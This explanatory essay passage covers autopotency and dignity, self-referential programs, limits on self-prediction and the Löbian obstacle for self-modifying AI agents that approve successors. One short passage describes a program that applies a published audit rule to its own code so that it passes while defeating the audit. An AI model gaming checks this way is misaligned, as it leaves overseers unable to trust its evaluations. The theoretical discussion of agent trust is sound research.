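- **Circumstance:** Many hardships exist only because someone allows them to continue, and staying calm is a weaker test when one can end the pressure at will.
- **Given character:** People who are anxious by nature can change that, so if they stay anxious it is because they have left themselves that way.

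Bostrom also saw a danger in editing emotions, which anyone in the Plastic World could do in a moment. People might use it "to clip the wings of their own souls", becoming so well adjusted that they lose their ideals, loves and hates.

### Dignity without hardship

In his essay, Bostrom asks whether such people could still have dignity. He takes his account of dignity from Aurel Kolnai (1900–1973), a Hungarian-born philosopher. Kolnai meant a quality that people have to different degrees, unlike the equal moral status that "human dignity" usually refers to. He associated it with composure, restraint and resistance to corrupting influences. He thought its opposite was a readiness to adapt to anything, which at its core is a refusal to bear the tension between how things are and how they should be.

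The inhabitants of the Plastic World can remove much of that tension whenever they like. Bostrom answered that they could choose to limit themselves. He distinguished "loud" values, such as justice and the relief of suffering, from "quiet" ones, such as respect for an ancient tree or even a melting snowman. Today, vaccinating a poor child always matters more than honouring the snowman. Once people have met the urgent needs, they could pay more attention to the quiet values and let these restrict what they do. They would then have a "dignity of the strong", which means self-restraint and care for things of value.

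Such restraint need not be arbitrary. Even people who can copy a redwood forest molecule for molecule have a reason to leave the original standing if they value the age of its trees, because a copy made yesterday doesn't share the original's past. Bostrom also suggested that the oldest tree might have a dignity that depends on being the oldest.

Charles T. Rubin rejected this answer in *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), a response that appeared in the same volume and was republished by The New Atlantis. He argued that Kolnai, who distrusted utopias, would almost certainly have opposed Bostrom's project. Kolnai cared most about being able "to endure what one 'gets'", without necessarily growing to like it. On Rubin's reading, dignity arises only in how people come to terms with things they did not choose or make. Autopotent people face no restraints except their own, so on this view they can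 have no dignity.

Rubin also doubted that they would restrain themselves. Kings who showed mercy were restrained by religious duties, a social order and fear of the future. The Plastic World has no obvious substitute for these. Rubin expected dignity there to become as rare as physical excellence in a mechanised society, perhaps surviving in "dignity games" staged for an audience.

One of Rubin's criticisms rests on a misreading. He says that Bostrom expects posthumans to be "Bayesian rationalists" who have no convictions, only beliefs that they constantly revise, but Bostrom's remark about such a person was part of a discussion of present-day culture.

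The best reply to Rubin's main argument is that autopotent people do face restraints they did not make, because they live among others. An autopotent person cannot, for example, bring back a friend who has left for good. Rubin could answer that this person never has to endure the loss, because she can delete her grief. But Bostrom held that an emotion's dignity depends partly on whether it is an appropriate response to the world. If she keeps the grief because the friendship deserved it, she is enduring something she did not choose and does not like. She chose only not to escape it, and her endurance may be more impressive because escape would have been so easy.

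This reply shows that dignity is possible in the Plastic World, but not that it would be common. An ordinary mourner has to endure grief, while an autopotent one can end it on any bad night. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that it is hard to predict whether people would heed the quiet values.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave a different reason to expect restraints that people do not choose, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). Once one kind of being can copy itself and pass on its traits, its descendants may multiply exponentially and compete for resources, even with beings who have no interest in reproducing. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may find that ten thousand other superintelligences have different plans for it. If this is right, people would soon lose the power to reshape the world as they like, although they might still control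 their own minds. Those who made themselves content with anything could lose resources to those who did not.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) returned to the subject and imagined a future in which people no longer need to do anything for practical reasons and human nature is "fully malleable". *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's digest of the book, explains the book's term "autopotency" as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states, which leaves out the self-knowledge in Bostrom's earlier definitions.

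Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is mainly about purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, where machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, where almost any effort is pointless. People who have lost their jobs can still exercise or learn a language. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could make them fit while they sleep, and machines could edit new skills straight into their brains.

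In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He asked whether people without those needs would become "contented pleasure blobs". Autopotent people could switch off any boredom or sense of uselessness, but their lives might still lack a purpose.

The Independent reported that the book offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Some of them concern experience, and in the interview Bostrom put pleasure first, then the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness. Another is artificial purpose, where people set themselves a goal and limit how they may reach it. His example was golf, which in 1997 he had expected direct pleasure to replace. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into 18 holes using only a club, so carrying it there by hand would not count.

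Control over one's own mind makes it harder to keep a game going. An autopotent golfer who is playing badly could make himself stop caring about the score, or feel exactly as if he had won. He would need a rule against editing himself, but he could also edit away his wish to follow it. People today can quit a game too, but they usually cannot decide to stop minding that they lost.

Purposes that come from other people are harder to escape. Bostrom described a person who wants to satisfy a friend's wish that they do something themselves. Sending a machine would not satisfy that wish. Many traditions are similar, because a ritual performed by robots may not count as keeping the tradition alive. An autopotent person could stop caring about the friend, but that would not satisfy the friend's wish either.

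Hammerton reports that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a life is meaningful only if it produces value in the world, which people in a deep utopia could no longer do. On Bostrom's own theory, a life can be meaningful through virtuously loving and appreciating what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

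### Which desires should choose

People who can change any desire need some basis for deciding which ones to have. Their second-order desires, or desires about what to desire, could guide them, but they can change those too. They might use third-order desires to choose their second-order ones, but the same question arises at every level.

Frankfurt faced a version of this regress in his 1971 essay. He argued that a person can stop it by identifying decisively with one of their desires, which settles the matter at every higher level. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. Marilyn Friedman added in "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986) that upbringing can shape higher-order desires as much as any others. A woman taught to value obedience might delete her frustration if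 she were autopotent, even though the frustration may express her better than her wish to be rid of it.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt later compared identification to checking a sum. He pointed out that someone who has checked the answer and is confident in it can reasonably stop checking. The comparison works less well for autopotent people, because they could produce the feeling of confidence directly and attach it to any desire, while a sum has a right answer regardless of how the person checking it feels.

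Endorsing one's own desires is therefore a weak standard. Suppose a person can have any of five characters, and each would choose a particular one to have next:

| Present character | Character it would choose |
|---|---|
| Ambitious | Contented |
| Contented | Contented |
| Devoted to a craft | Devoted to a craft |
| Sociable | Solitary |
| Solitary | Sociable |

The ambitious person becomes contented and stays that way. The devoted person never changes. The sociable person switches back and forth forever, unless they foresee the cycle and decide to stop. If there are finitely many characters and each always makes the same choice, repeated redesign must end in a character that chooses itself or in a cycle. Here two characters choose themselves, and nothing in the table makes one better than the other. The character a person ends up with depends on the one they started with, which they did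 not choose. Bostrom's 1997 forecast similarly depends on what powerful people happen to want when the technology arrives.

Watson himself thought that people also judge what is worth wanting, and that these judgements differ from desires. If such judgements can be true or false regardless of what anyone wants, redesigning a mind does not change which ones are true. The true judgements might provide a fixed standard, but autopotent people could also edit their own judgement, and might then no longer recognise that standard.

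Frankfurt suggested another kind of limit in "Rationality and the Unthinkable" (1988). People cannot bring themselves to do certain things, even when they have the power and opportunity. He argued that someone without such limits would have too little stable character to make serious decisions. A parent with complete control over their own mind might find it unthinkable to delete their love for their child, and could judge every other change by whether it served that love. This standard would last as long as the parent refused to change it, but small edits might not seem unthinkable, and if each one weakened the love by 1 percent, about half of it would be left after 69 edits.

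## A program that knows its own code and tries to predict itself

Someone who redesigns a mind needs to know what is in it, so any limit on self-knowledge may also limit power over oneself. Members of the Extropians list argued about these limits in November 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The mathematics of effective perfection*, gave a reason why no mind could describe itself perfectly. Some part of the mind is always observing, and nothing observes that part at the same moment. "The observer is always smaller than the observed", so the observer has no room for a full description.

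Hal Finney, a cryptographer who posted to the list, answered that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can build a copy of itself. The argument would be that such a machine needs a plan of itself, but the plan is smaller than the machine and so must leave something out. Yet living cells copy themselves, and the mathematician John von Neumann designed an automaton that does too. The mistake is easiest to see in a very short program.

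### A program that prints itself

Finney described how beginners go wrong when they try to write a program that prints its own text. They start with a separate command to print each character. In the programming language C, such a command is about 14 characters long, so each one prints a single character but adds about 14 to the text the program has to print, and the gap grows with every line.

The solution is to store part of the program as text and use that text twice. This line is a complete program in the language Python:

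```
t = 't = {!r}; print(t.format(t))'; print(t.format(t))
```

The first instruction gives the name `t` to the text between the quotation marks, which contains a gap written `{!r}`. The second instruction fills the gap with a copy of the whole text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The program therefore prints `t = `, then the quoted text, then `; print(t.format(t))`, reproducing all 54 of its own characters.

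The stored text describes everything in the program except itself, leaving a gap that the program fills when it runs. The description therefore does not need a smaller description inside it, with a still smaller one inside that. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) divides a self-printing program into two complementary sub-programs. The first holds a description of the second, and the second works out the first by putting quotation marks around what it finds. Finney similarly argued that if a mind's self-model is a coded version of everything else in the system, adding it brings in no new information that would need describing.

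### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. This one counts the characters:

```
t = 't = {!r}; print(len(t.format(t)))'; print(len(t.format(t)))
```

It prints 64, which is its own length. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own code in any task a computer can carry out. His recursion theorem is usually stated for a procedure *f* that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another. For any such *f*, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*).

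By the theorem, every program has a version that has its own full description and can use it. Let *T* be any task that uses a program's text *p* and an ordinary input *x*, and let *f* turn each text *p* into the program "carry out *T* on *p* and whatever input arrives". The theorem provides a program *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*), so when *e* receives *x*, it carries out *T* on its own text and *x*. A lift controller, for example, could count its own instructions, look for conflicting rules, or send the manufacturer a copy of itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-printing programs and von Neumann's automaton, which builds a machine from its own description, as direct consequences of the theorem.

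A list member with the username xgl objected that in a self-copying automaton "there's no one home". People outside can see that the copy is perfect, but it is far from obvious that the automaton can. This is a fair criticism of the self-printing program, which only prints its text. The recursion theorem partly answers it, because a program can run any analysis on its own text that it could run on another program's. The theorem does not settle whether such an analysis ever amounts to understanding.

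The description can also stop being true. Suppose someone adds a space before the last bracket of the counting program. Python ignores the space, so the program still prints 64, but it is now 65 characters long. It reconstructs its text from `t`, which has not changed, so nothing in its calculation reveals the error. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar problem with an AI that simulates an AI that simulates another, and so on. The first AI might verify that all the AIs it simulates are identical, but it still could not be certain that it was identical to them. A system that edits itself has to update its description with every edit, or its self-knowledge becomes false.

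### An exact record of the present state

A self-description leaves out the system's present state. An exact live record of that state, kept inside the system, would always have to show every value the system holds, including those in the record itself.

A machine with three switches, each up or down, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. If two of the switches serve as the record of the machine's state, the record has only four possible values, so at least two states must share one. When that value appears, the record doesn't determine which of those states the machine is in. The same is true of any system with *N* states whose record has fewer than *N* values. In this machine, a record with eight values needs all three switches, so the record is the whole machine.

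The argument counts only states that can occur. Suppose another machine has eight switches, four working switches and four that always copy them. Only 16 of the 256 combinations occur, and the four copies are enough to identify each one. Finney's idea of a model that is a coded version of everything else would work this way if applied to the present state. This method uses half the machine's memory and depends on the copying never failing. If a fault flips one of the working switches, the machine enters one of the other 240 combinations, but the copy looks the same as it would in a machine without the fault.

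A record can also be short if the state has a pattern, since "a thousand zeros" describes a thousand values in three words. But no coding scheme can do this for most states. Fewer than 1 in 500 possible memory contents can have a description at least ten bits (0s or 1s) shorter than the contents themselves. Real machines do better because their memories are full of patterns, but not every state is guaranteed to have one.

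*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a physical system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system is deterministic or partly random. The proof assumes that the system includes more than the observer, so that the whole system can be in two different states while the observer's state is the same. The result does not apply to the eight-switch machine if we count only its 16 healthy states, but it does if we count all 256.

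The result is about all of a system's present states taken together. A system may still measure part of its state, or learn exactly what state it was in earlier. For example, a laptop that hibernates copies its working memory to disk and could examine the copy after it wakes. Someone outside the system could also record its whole state, because the record would not be part of the system.

### A machine that does the opposite

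Knowing one's own program and present state may not be enough to predict what one will do. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simple box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. The box is easy to build and follows fixed rules. A bystander who sees which prediction goes in can tell which light will flash, but whoever has to enter a prediction will always be wrong.

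A box with two lights that responds to two predictions can follow only four rules:

| Rule | Light after the prediction "red" | Light after the prediction "green" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Always green | Green | Green | "Green" |
| Agree | Red | Green | Both |
| Do the opposite | Green | Red | Neither |

Under three of the four rules, at least one prediction comes true. Predictions about amounts can often come true too, even when they affect the result. Suppose a novelist writes four pages a day, plus one more for every two pages she has forecast. If she forecasts eight pages, she will write 4 + 4 = 8 pages.

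The fourth rule leads to a theorem about programs. Suppose someone claims to have a perfect predictor. It is a program that reads the text of any other program, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether that program will print "red". By Kleene's theorem, a programmer could then write a program called Contrary that does the following:

1. It reconstructs its own text.
2. It runs the predictor on that text.
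3. If the predictor's answer is that Contrary will print "red", it prints "green". Otherwise it prints "red".

The predictor always finishes, so Contrary always prints something, and the prediction is always wrong. The argument doesn't depend on anything else about how the predictor works, so every such predictor fails on at least one program. This is called a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, the cases where a program reads its own text lie on the diagonal, and the proof reverses the outcomes there.

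A small change gives the halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Contrary now runs forever if it is predicted to stop, and stops if it is predicted to run forever. Therefore, no program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a test could identify exactly which payroll programs ever calculate the wrong tax. A programmer could write a payroll program that runs the test on its own text, then calculates correctly if the test flags it and incorrectly if the test doesn't, so the test would be wrong either way. The logician Noson Yanofsky uses this argument to derive Rice's theorem from Kleene's in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.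 Rice's theorem covers only what a program does, not its text, so it doesn't stop a program from counting its own characters.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) applies the same construction to audits. If an auditor publishes the exact rule for judging a program, someone can write a program that applies the rule to its own description and behaves in a way that passes but defeats the audit's purpose.

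Rice's theorem also limits how well a system can choose changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goals because it knows what every possible change to itself would do. No real program could work this out for every possible replacement. But a system could make only changes it can analyse, much as the payroll clerk can safely change the tax rate after learning which byte holds it.

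### Why a system can't outrun itself

The halting problem allows programs unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd added a deadline in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He considered "deciders" that answer yes or no to a question, and counted silence at the deadline as a no. He used a 1965 argument by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that any general method of predicting these answers must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

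Suppose the deadline is two million steps, and a predictor can work out any decider's answer within one million. A decider could run the predictor on itself and then give the opposite answer. If the extra work takes 1,000 steps, the decider finishes within 1,001,000 steps, before the deadline, and the prediction is wrong. The same would happen to any predictor that always finished within 1,999,000 steps. A predictor that is right about every decider must therefore sometimes take nearly the full two million steps, or more.

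A program can't get around this by running a full copy of itself. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that simulates itself to find out what it will answer. Each simulated AI does the same. If the first AI waits for a result, all the others wait too, and no answer arrives until the first one stops waiting.

Shortcuts are still possible in some cases. A program with a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, takes about a million steps. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three steps. If the program had its own code and could recognise what the loop does, it could use the formula to predict its output long before the loop finished.

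Lloyd's own example of a choice that is hard for the chooser to predict shows that someone else may predict it easily. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and feel that he might order anything, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

In Lloyd's "Turing test", deciders ask themselves whether a computer could simulate their reasoning, whether they can simulate their own behaviour at least in part, and whether they can predict their decisions. Lloyd holds that anyone who answers yes to all of these is lying. This is too strong. His theorem rules out predicting every decision in advance, but people who know that they always order the same lunch can truthfully say they can predict that decision.

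### Predicting one's own choices

Philosophers discussed self-prediction long before Lloyd. Karl Popper argued in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) that prediction has limits even in a world that obeys Newton's laws. According to Izolda Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work. He returned to the subject in *The Open Universe*. John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future.

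Popper argued against what he called "scientific" determinism, the view that someone inside the world could in principle predict any event as precisely as they liked. Takács goes further and argues that this kind of determinism contradicts itself. That may be right if determinism means predictability from within, but it gives no reason to think the future is open. Ismael's box is completely deterministic, and the prediction a person enters determines which light flashes. The prediction fails because of how the box is wired to respond to it.

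Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, gave a different argument in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). Suppose a scientist with perfect knowledge of Ana's brain calculates that she will choose tea. The calculation describes a brain that does not yet contain the belief "I will choose tea". If Ana came to believe the forecast, her brain would change, and the calculation would be out of date. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would be correct if Ana believed it, but it would describe a brain that already contains the belief, and hers does not. MacKay concluded that until Ana makes up her mind, there is no forecast that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject, and that she is free in this sense.

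The argument works for a complete description of Ana's brain, because any new belief changes the brain. It is less convincing about her choice of drink. If she is like the box that always flashes red, and would choose tea whatever she believed about the forecast, then "Ana will choose tea" is true and she would be mistaken to reject it.

How much a prediction affects whether it comes true depends on what is being predicted. Ismael points out that forecasters can ignore this effect for tides in New Zealand, but not for elections or share prices, because people act on those forecasts. Someone who forecasts their own behaviour has a similar problem, since they will usually know the forecast when they act.

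### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, then at NASA, found that some earlier arguments against self-prediction were too informal and partly wrong. One was that a prediction cannot account for the effect of learning it. Wolpert replied that engineers already have methods for this, such as adaptive control theory, which deals with systems that adjust as they learn. The novelist who correctly forecasts eight pages is a simple case of a prediction that accounts for its own effect.

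Wolpert replaced these arguments with a theorem about anything that predicts, observes or remembers, which he models as an inference device. The device has a setup, which includes the question, the program and any information supplied, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

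No device can reliably answer every yes-or-no question. For example, no device can correctly answer "Will your conclusion be no?", because whichever answer it reaches, the other one is correct.

Wolpert also gave a version that looks less like wordplay because it is about the state of the world. In it, a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at noon. Each state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display leads, by the laws of physics, to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer has to predict whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the set of these later states. The question does not mention the display, but the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the display shows "no".

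More computing power would not help, even if the computer could solve the halting problem. Loading the correct answer into the program beforehand would not help either, because the display still could not show it. The theorem does not depend on chaos or quantum physics. Its definitions do not involve the order of events, so it applies to memory as well as prediction, and no device can be an infallible record of everything in its own past.

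In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert considered whether a second device could answer the question that the first cannot, with an overseer choosing which device to consult. But the devices and the overseer together form a larger device, and there is a question that it cannot answer either. Similarly, a mind could have a separate part that predicts the rest, but the whole mind still could not predict everything about itself. This holds even if the universe has only finitely many states.

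The theorem still allows a lot of useful self-knowledge. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. He noted that the limits often do not matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions and not to every question.

### Whether self-knowledge can be "effectively perfect"

In his November 2000 message, Yudkowsky accepted that Turing's argument rules out "absolute self-knowledge", but thought that a sufficiently advanced mind could come close enough that the difference wouldn't matter. He compared this to the "effectively perfect" knowledge that a dropped glass will fall. The air molecules beneath the glass could all move upwards at once and hold it up, but this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

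A mind could achieve this by describing itself in slightly less than full detail. Yudkowsky's example was a person who describes their brain in terms of minicolumns, small groups of neurons. The description ignores individual neurons, so the neurons have room to store it. But storing it makes individual neurons matter, so the description is never quite complete. Yudkowsky still expected that a mind could rely on such a description for a decillion (10^33) years, and for longer if its memory kept growing.

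Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had pulled these figures "out of a hat", because the comparison with molecules gives no error rate for minds. Goertzel also expected a mind to make more mistakes on tasks near the limit of its abilities, and understanding itself might be one of those tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that they could not get actual figures, but thought the question belonged to cognitive science, not mathematics. He argued that people understand themselves badly because they cannot observe their own neurons or build tools to study the levels in between, and that a mind that could do both would understand itself much better.

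Yudkowsky is probably right about the benefit of better access, but Goertzel's criticism of the comparison is sound. A glass falls reliably because the random movements of countless molecules average out, but a program's errors do not, since a single wrong instruction can change everything the program does afterwards.

John Clark, another member of the list, doubted that even effectively perfect self-knowledge was possible. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved. A mind working on it might find a proof tomorrow, or a counterexample, or go on forever and find neither. Clark thought that nobody could give these outcomes meaningful probabilities, so no mind could know even roughly what it would come up with.

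In a reply dated 29 November, a writer whose name is missing from the archive objected that Clark was asking for too much, because some questions about a mind's future would take infinite computing power to answer and nobody expects such answers on other subjects. The writer compared self-knowledge to knowing the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Someone can know the rule perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a given pattern will ever settle down. The writer thought it was more interesting to ask whether a mind could have a complete and accurate model of itself as it is now.

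This useful distinction meets Clark's objection. But the counting argument gives a reason, which the writer did not see, why future minds could not answer every question about their present state, even leaving aside trick questions. A mind may know all its rules, but a complete live model of its state needs as many distinct values as the mind has states.

Finney had also dismissed trick questions, such as asking an AI, "Will you answer 'No' to this question?" Neither yes nor no is correct, however well the AI understands itself, so Finney concluded that unanswerable questions do not prove that a mind can't fully understand itself. He was right that the failure need not come from ignorance. But Ismael's box shows that the problem isn't only about words, because which light flashes is an ordinary fact that a bystander can know in advance. A person who understands every wire in the box still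 cannot enter a correct prediction.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge are possible

An autoscient system is possible if "inner workings" means its program and how its parts work together. Kleene's theorem shows how to give the system a full description of itself, which it could study as an engineer would. If the term also covers every value the system currently holds, the system would need to keep a coded copy of everything else in its memory, and would be autoscient only while that copy stayed accurate.

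A few systems could also know everything they will ever do, as Porter's term "auto-omniscient" suggests. For example, a program that only prints "I will print this sentence and then stop" predicts its own output completely and correctly. But a system that can run any program and answer any question about its own future cannot always be right. Whether a system can know that its own reasoning is sound is a separate question, which depends on theorems by Gödel and Löb.

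None of these results affects Bostrom's autopotent system, which needs only a general understanding of its architecture. His pleasure-seeking superintelligence has to know which part of itself produces pleasure and how to switch it on. It doesn't need to record its present state exactly or predict every later thought.

Ordinary systems also often predict themselves. A program that copies files can estimate when it will finish from the amount of data left and its recent speed. A lift controller can predict the order of its stops because it works them out in a fraction of a second, while the lift takes minutes to make them, and because it has no rule that makes it do the opposite of its plan.

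Such predictions usually fail because of something outside the system, such as a passenger who presses another button. Ismael notes that a system inside the world can never be sure it has taken everything into account, since something it has not yet detected may still arrive. A system can allow for this by giving probabilities instead of definite forecasts.

People can also make a prediction true by deciding to. Someone who says "I will be on the 7:40 train tomorrow" has usually made a decision rather than calculated what their brain will do, and having said it gives them another reason to get up in time. They are like the box that agrees with whatever prediction it receives, except that they can fail to do what they predicted, for example by oversleeping.

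## An agent asked to trust a successor that reasons as it does

A system's ability to establish that its own reasoning is sound matters most when it designs its replacement. The old version will not be in charge after the change, so it must decide beforehand whether to rely on conclusions the new version has not yet reached.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). A tiling agent would approve building another agent much like itself, with similar goals, so that the design could repeat from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor. The agents in the paper act only on proof, which makes it surprisingly hard for them to approve successors that reason as they do.

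### What the agent has to prove

Suppose an agent controls the lifts in a building, and its goal *G* is that no door ever opens onto an empty shaft. It has a formal theory *T* that covers arithmetic, the lifts and the programs that run them. It takes an action *b* only if it finds a proof in *T* that *b* leads to *G*, written *T* ⊢ (*b* → *G*), where "⊢" means "proves" and "→" means "if … then".

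An engineer offers the agent a successor with the same theory, goal and rule but a faster computer, so it can find proofs that the present agent never would. If the successor finds no proof for any other action, it locks the doors permanently, an action that *T* can easily prove safe.

Installing the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it leads to *G*. The natural argument has three steps:

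1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action leads to *G*. The agent can prove this by reading the successor's program.
2. So whatever the successor does, *T* proves that it leads to *G*.
3. So whatever the successor does will in fact lead to *G*.

The last step, from step 2 to step 3, needs an extra assumption. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in *T*", which *T* can express because a program can check proofs. *T* must then prove □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every action *b* the successor might take. An agent that wants to rely on anything its successor may conclude needs *T* to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ. Together, these statements amount to "whatever *T* proves is true", which logicians call a reflection principle.

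### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns one instance of this principle. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statement ¬□⊥, "*T* does not prove a contradiction", means that *T* is consistent, and logicians abbreviate it as Con(*T*). The theorem is that a consistent formal theory *T* with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (*T* ⊬ Con(*T*)). Because ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, such a theory cannot prove the reflection principle for every statement.

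In 1955, Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove an instance "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. Stated formally, Löb's theorem is that if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥, since a theory that proved □⊥ → ⊥ would also prove ⊥.

The proof relies on three facts about *T*:

- If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*, because it can check the proof of *A*.
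- *T* proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*, because anyone can join the two proofs together.
- *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*, which is the first fact carried out inside *T*.

It also needs a statement *L* that means "if *T* proves this very statement, then φ". Gödel's method for building such statements resembles the trick that lets a program contain its own text. *T* proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → φ. Now suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ:

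1. By the construction of *L*, *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → φ).
2. By the first fact, *T* proves that it proves this. Using the second fact twice then gives □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ).
3. By the third fact, *T* proves □*L* → □□*L*. It therefore proves □*L* → □φ.
4. *T* proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □*L* → φ.
5. But □*L* → φ is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
6. By the first fact, *T* proves □*L*.
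7. From steps 4 and 6, *T* proves φ.

The argument does not depend on what φ is about. If *T* proved the reflection principle for "opening every door at once is safe", it would also prove that opening every door at once is safe.

### The Löbian obstacle

For the lift agent, Löb's theorem means that *T* proves □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) only if it proves *b* → *G*. The argument for installing the successor therefore works only if *T* proves that every action the successor might take is safe, including actions the successor would reject. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

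An agent would gain little from a faster successor if it had to check each of the successor's actions beforehand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states the "Vingean Principle" that a good theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found it hard to write characters more intelligent than himself.

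The obstacle does not stop the agent from accepting a proof it can see. For any particular string *p*, *T* proves "if *p* is a proof of *A*, then *A*". If *p* is a proof of *A*, then *T* proves *A*, and the conditional follows. If *p* is not a proof of *A*, then *T* proves that it is not, and the conditional holds trivially. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) traces this fact to Gödel.

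The successor could therefore send each proof to the old agent, which would check it and then act. The logician Nik Weaver proposed something similar in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), where the second agent may think but not act. A machine that rewrites itself might similarly have to place some parts of its program off limits. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, so the arrangement would help. But the old agent would have to keep running indefinitely, and the lifts could respond no faster than it could check the proofs.

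### A ladder of weaker theories

An agent can prove that a theory is sound if the agent's own theory is stronger. Let *T*₀ be the original theory, *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the reflection principle for *T*₀, *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the reflection principle for *T*₁, and so on. If *T*₀ is sound, so is every later theory, because each step adds only true statements. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because no theory in the series contains the reflection principle for itself.

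| Generation | Its theory | Theories it can prove sound | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *T*₃ | *T*₂, *T*₁, *T*₀ | One that uses *T*₂ or anything weaker |
| Second | *T*₂ | *T*₁, *T*₀ | One that uses *T*₁ or *T*₀ |
| Third | *T*₁ | *T*₀ | One that uses *T*₀ |
| Fourth | *T*₀ | Only theories weaker than *T*₀ | None that uses *T*₀ |

The fourth agent can run the lifts but cannot approve an identical copy of itself on a new computer. It may still approve a successor that uses less of its theory, but that successor would be weaker still. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms and can prove that any finite selection of them is sound.

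Starting with a larger *n* only postpones the problem. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀₀ can have a thousand generations of successors. A theory that combines all the *T*ₙ would let the agent choose *n* when it builds its first successor, but it would have to choose some number, which would then fall by one with each later generation.

The machines also lose mathematical ability as they gain speed. The third agent can prove that a search for contradictions in *T*₀ will never find one, but the fourth cannot. This loss may never affect a lift. More strangely, the fourth agent acts on every theorem it proves in *T*₀ but would refuse to install another agent that did exactly the same.

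### A ladder with no bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an infinite descending sequence of theories, in which every agent can approve a successor. The sequence needs a claim that calculation can confirm for each number but that the theories cannot prove for all numbers at once. One such claim, assuming that set theory is consistent, is "The number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory."

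Let *U*ₙ be ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption "if no number up to *n* encodes a contradiction in set theory, then whatever *U*ₙ₊₁ proves is true". An agent that uses *U*₅ can check the numbers up to 5, prove that *U*₆ is sound and approve a successor that uses *U*₆. That successor can approve one that uses *U*₇, and so on forever.

These theories are consistent if set theory is, but they are not sound. By an argument like Löb's, each proves that the sequence must stop somewhere, which could happen only if set theory contained a contradiction. Every agent in the sequence therefore believes something almost certainly false.

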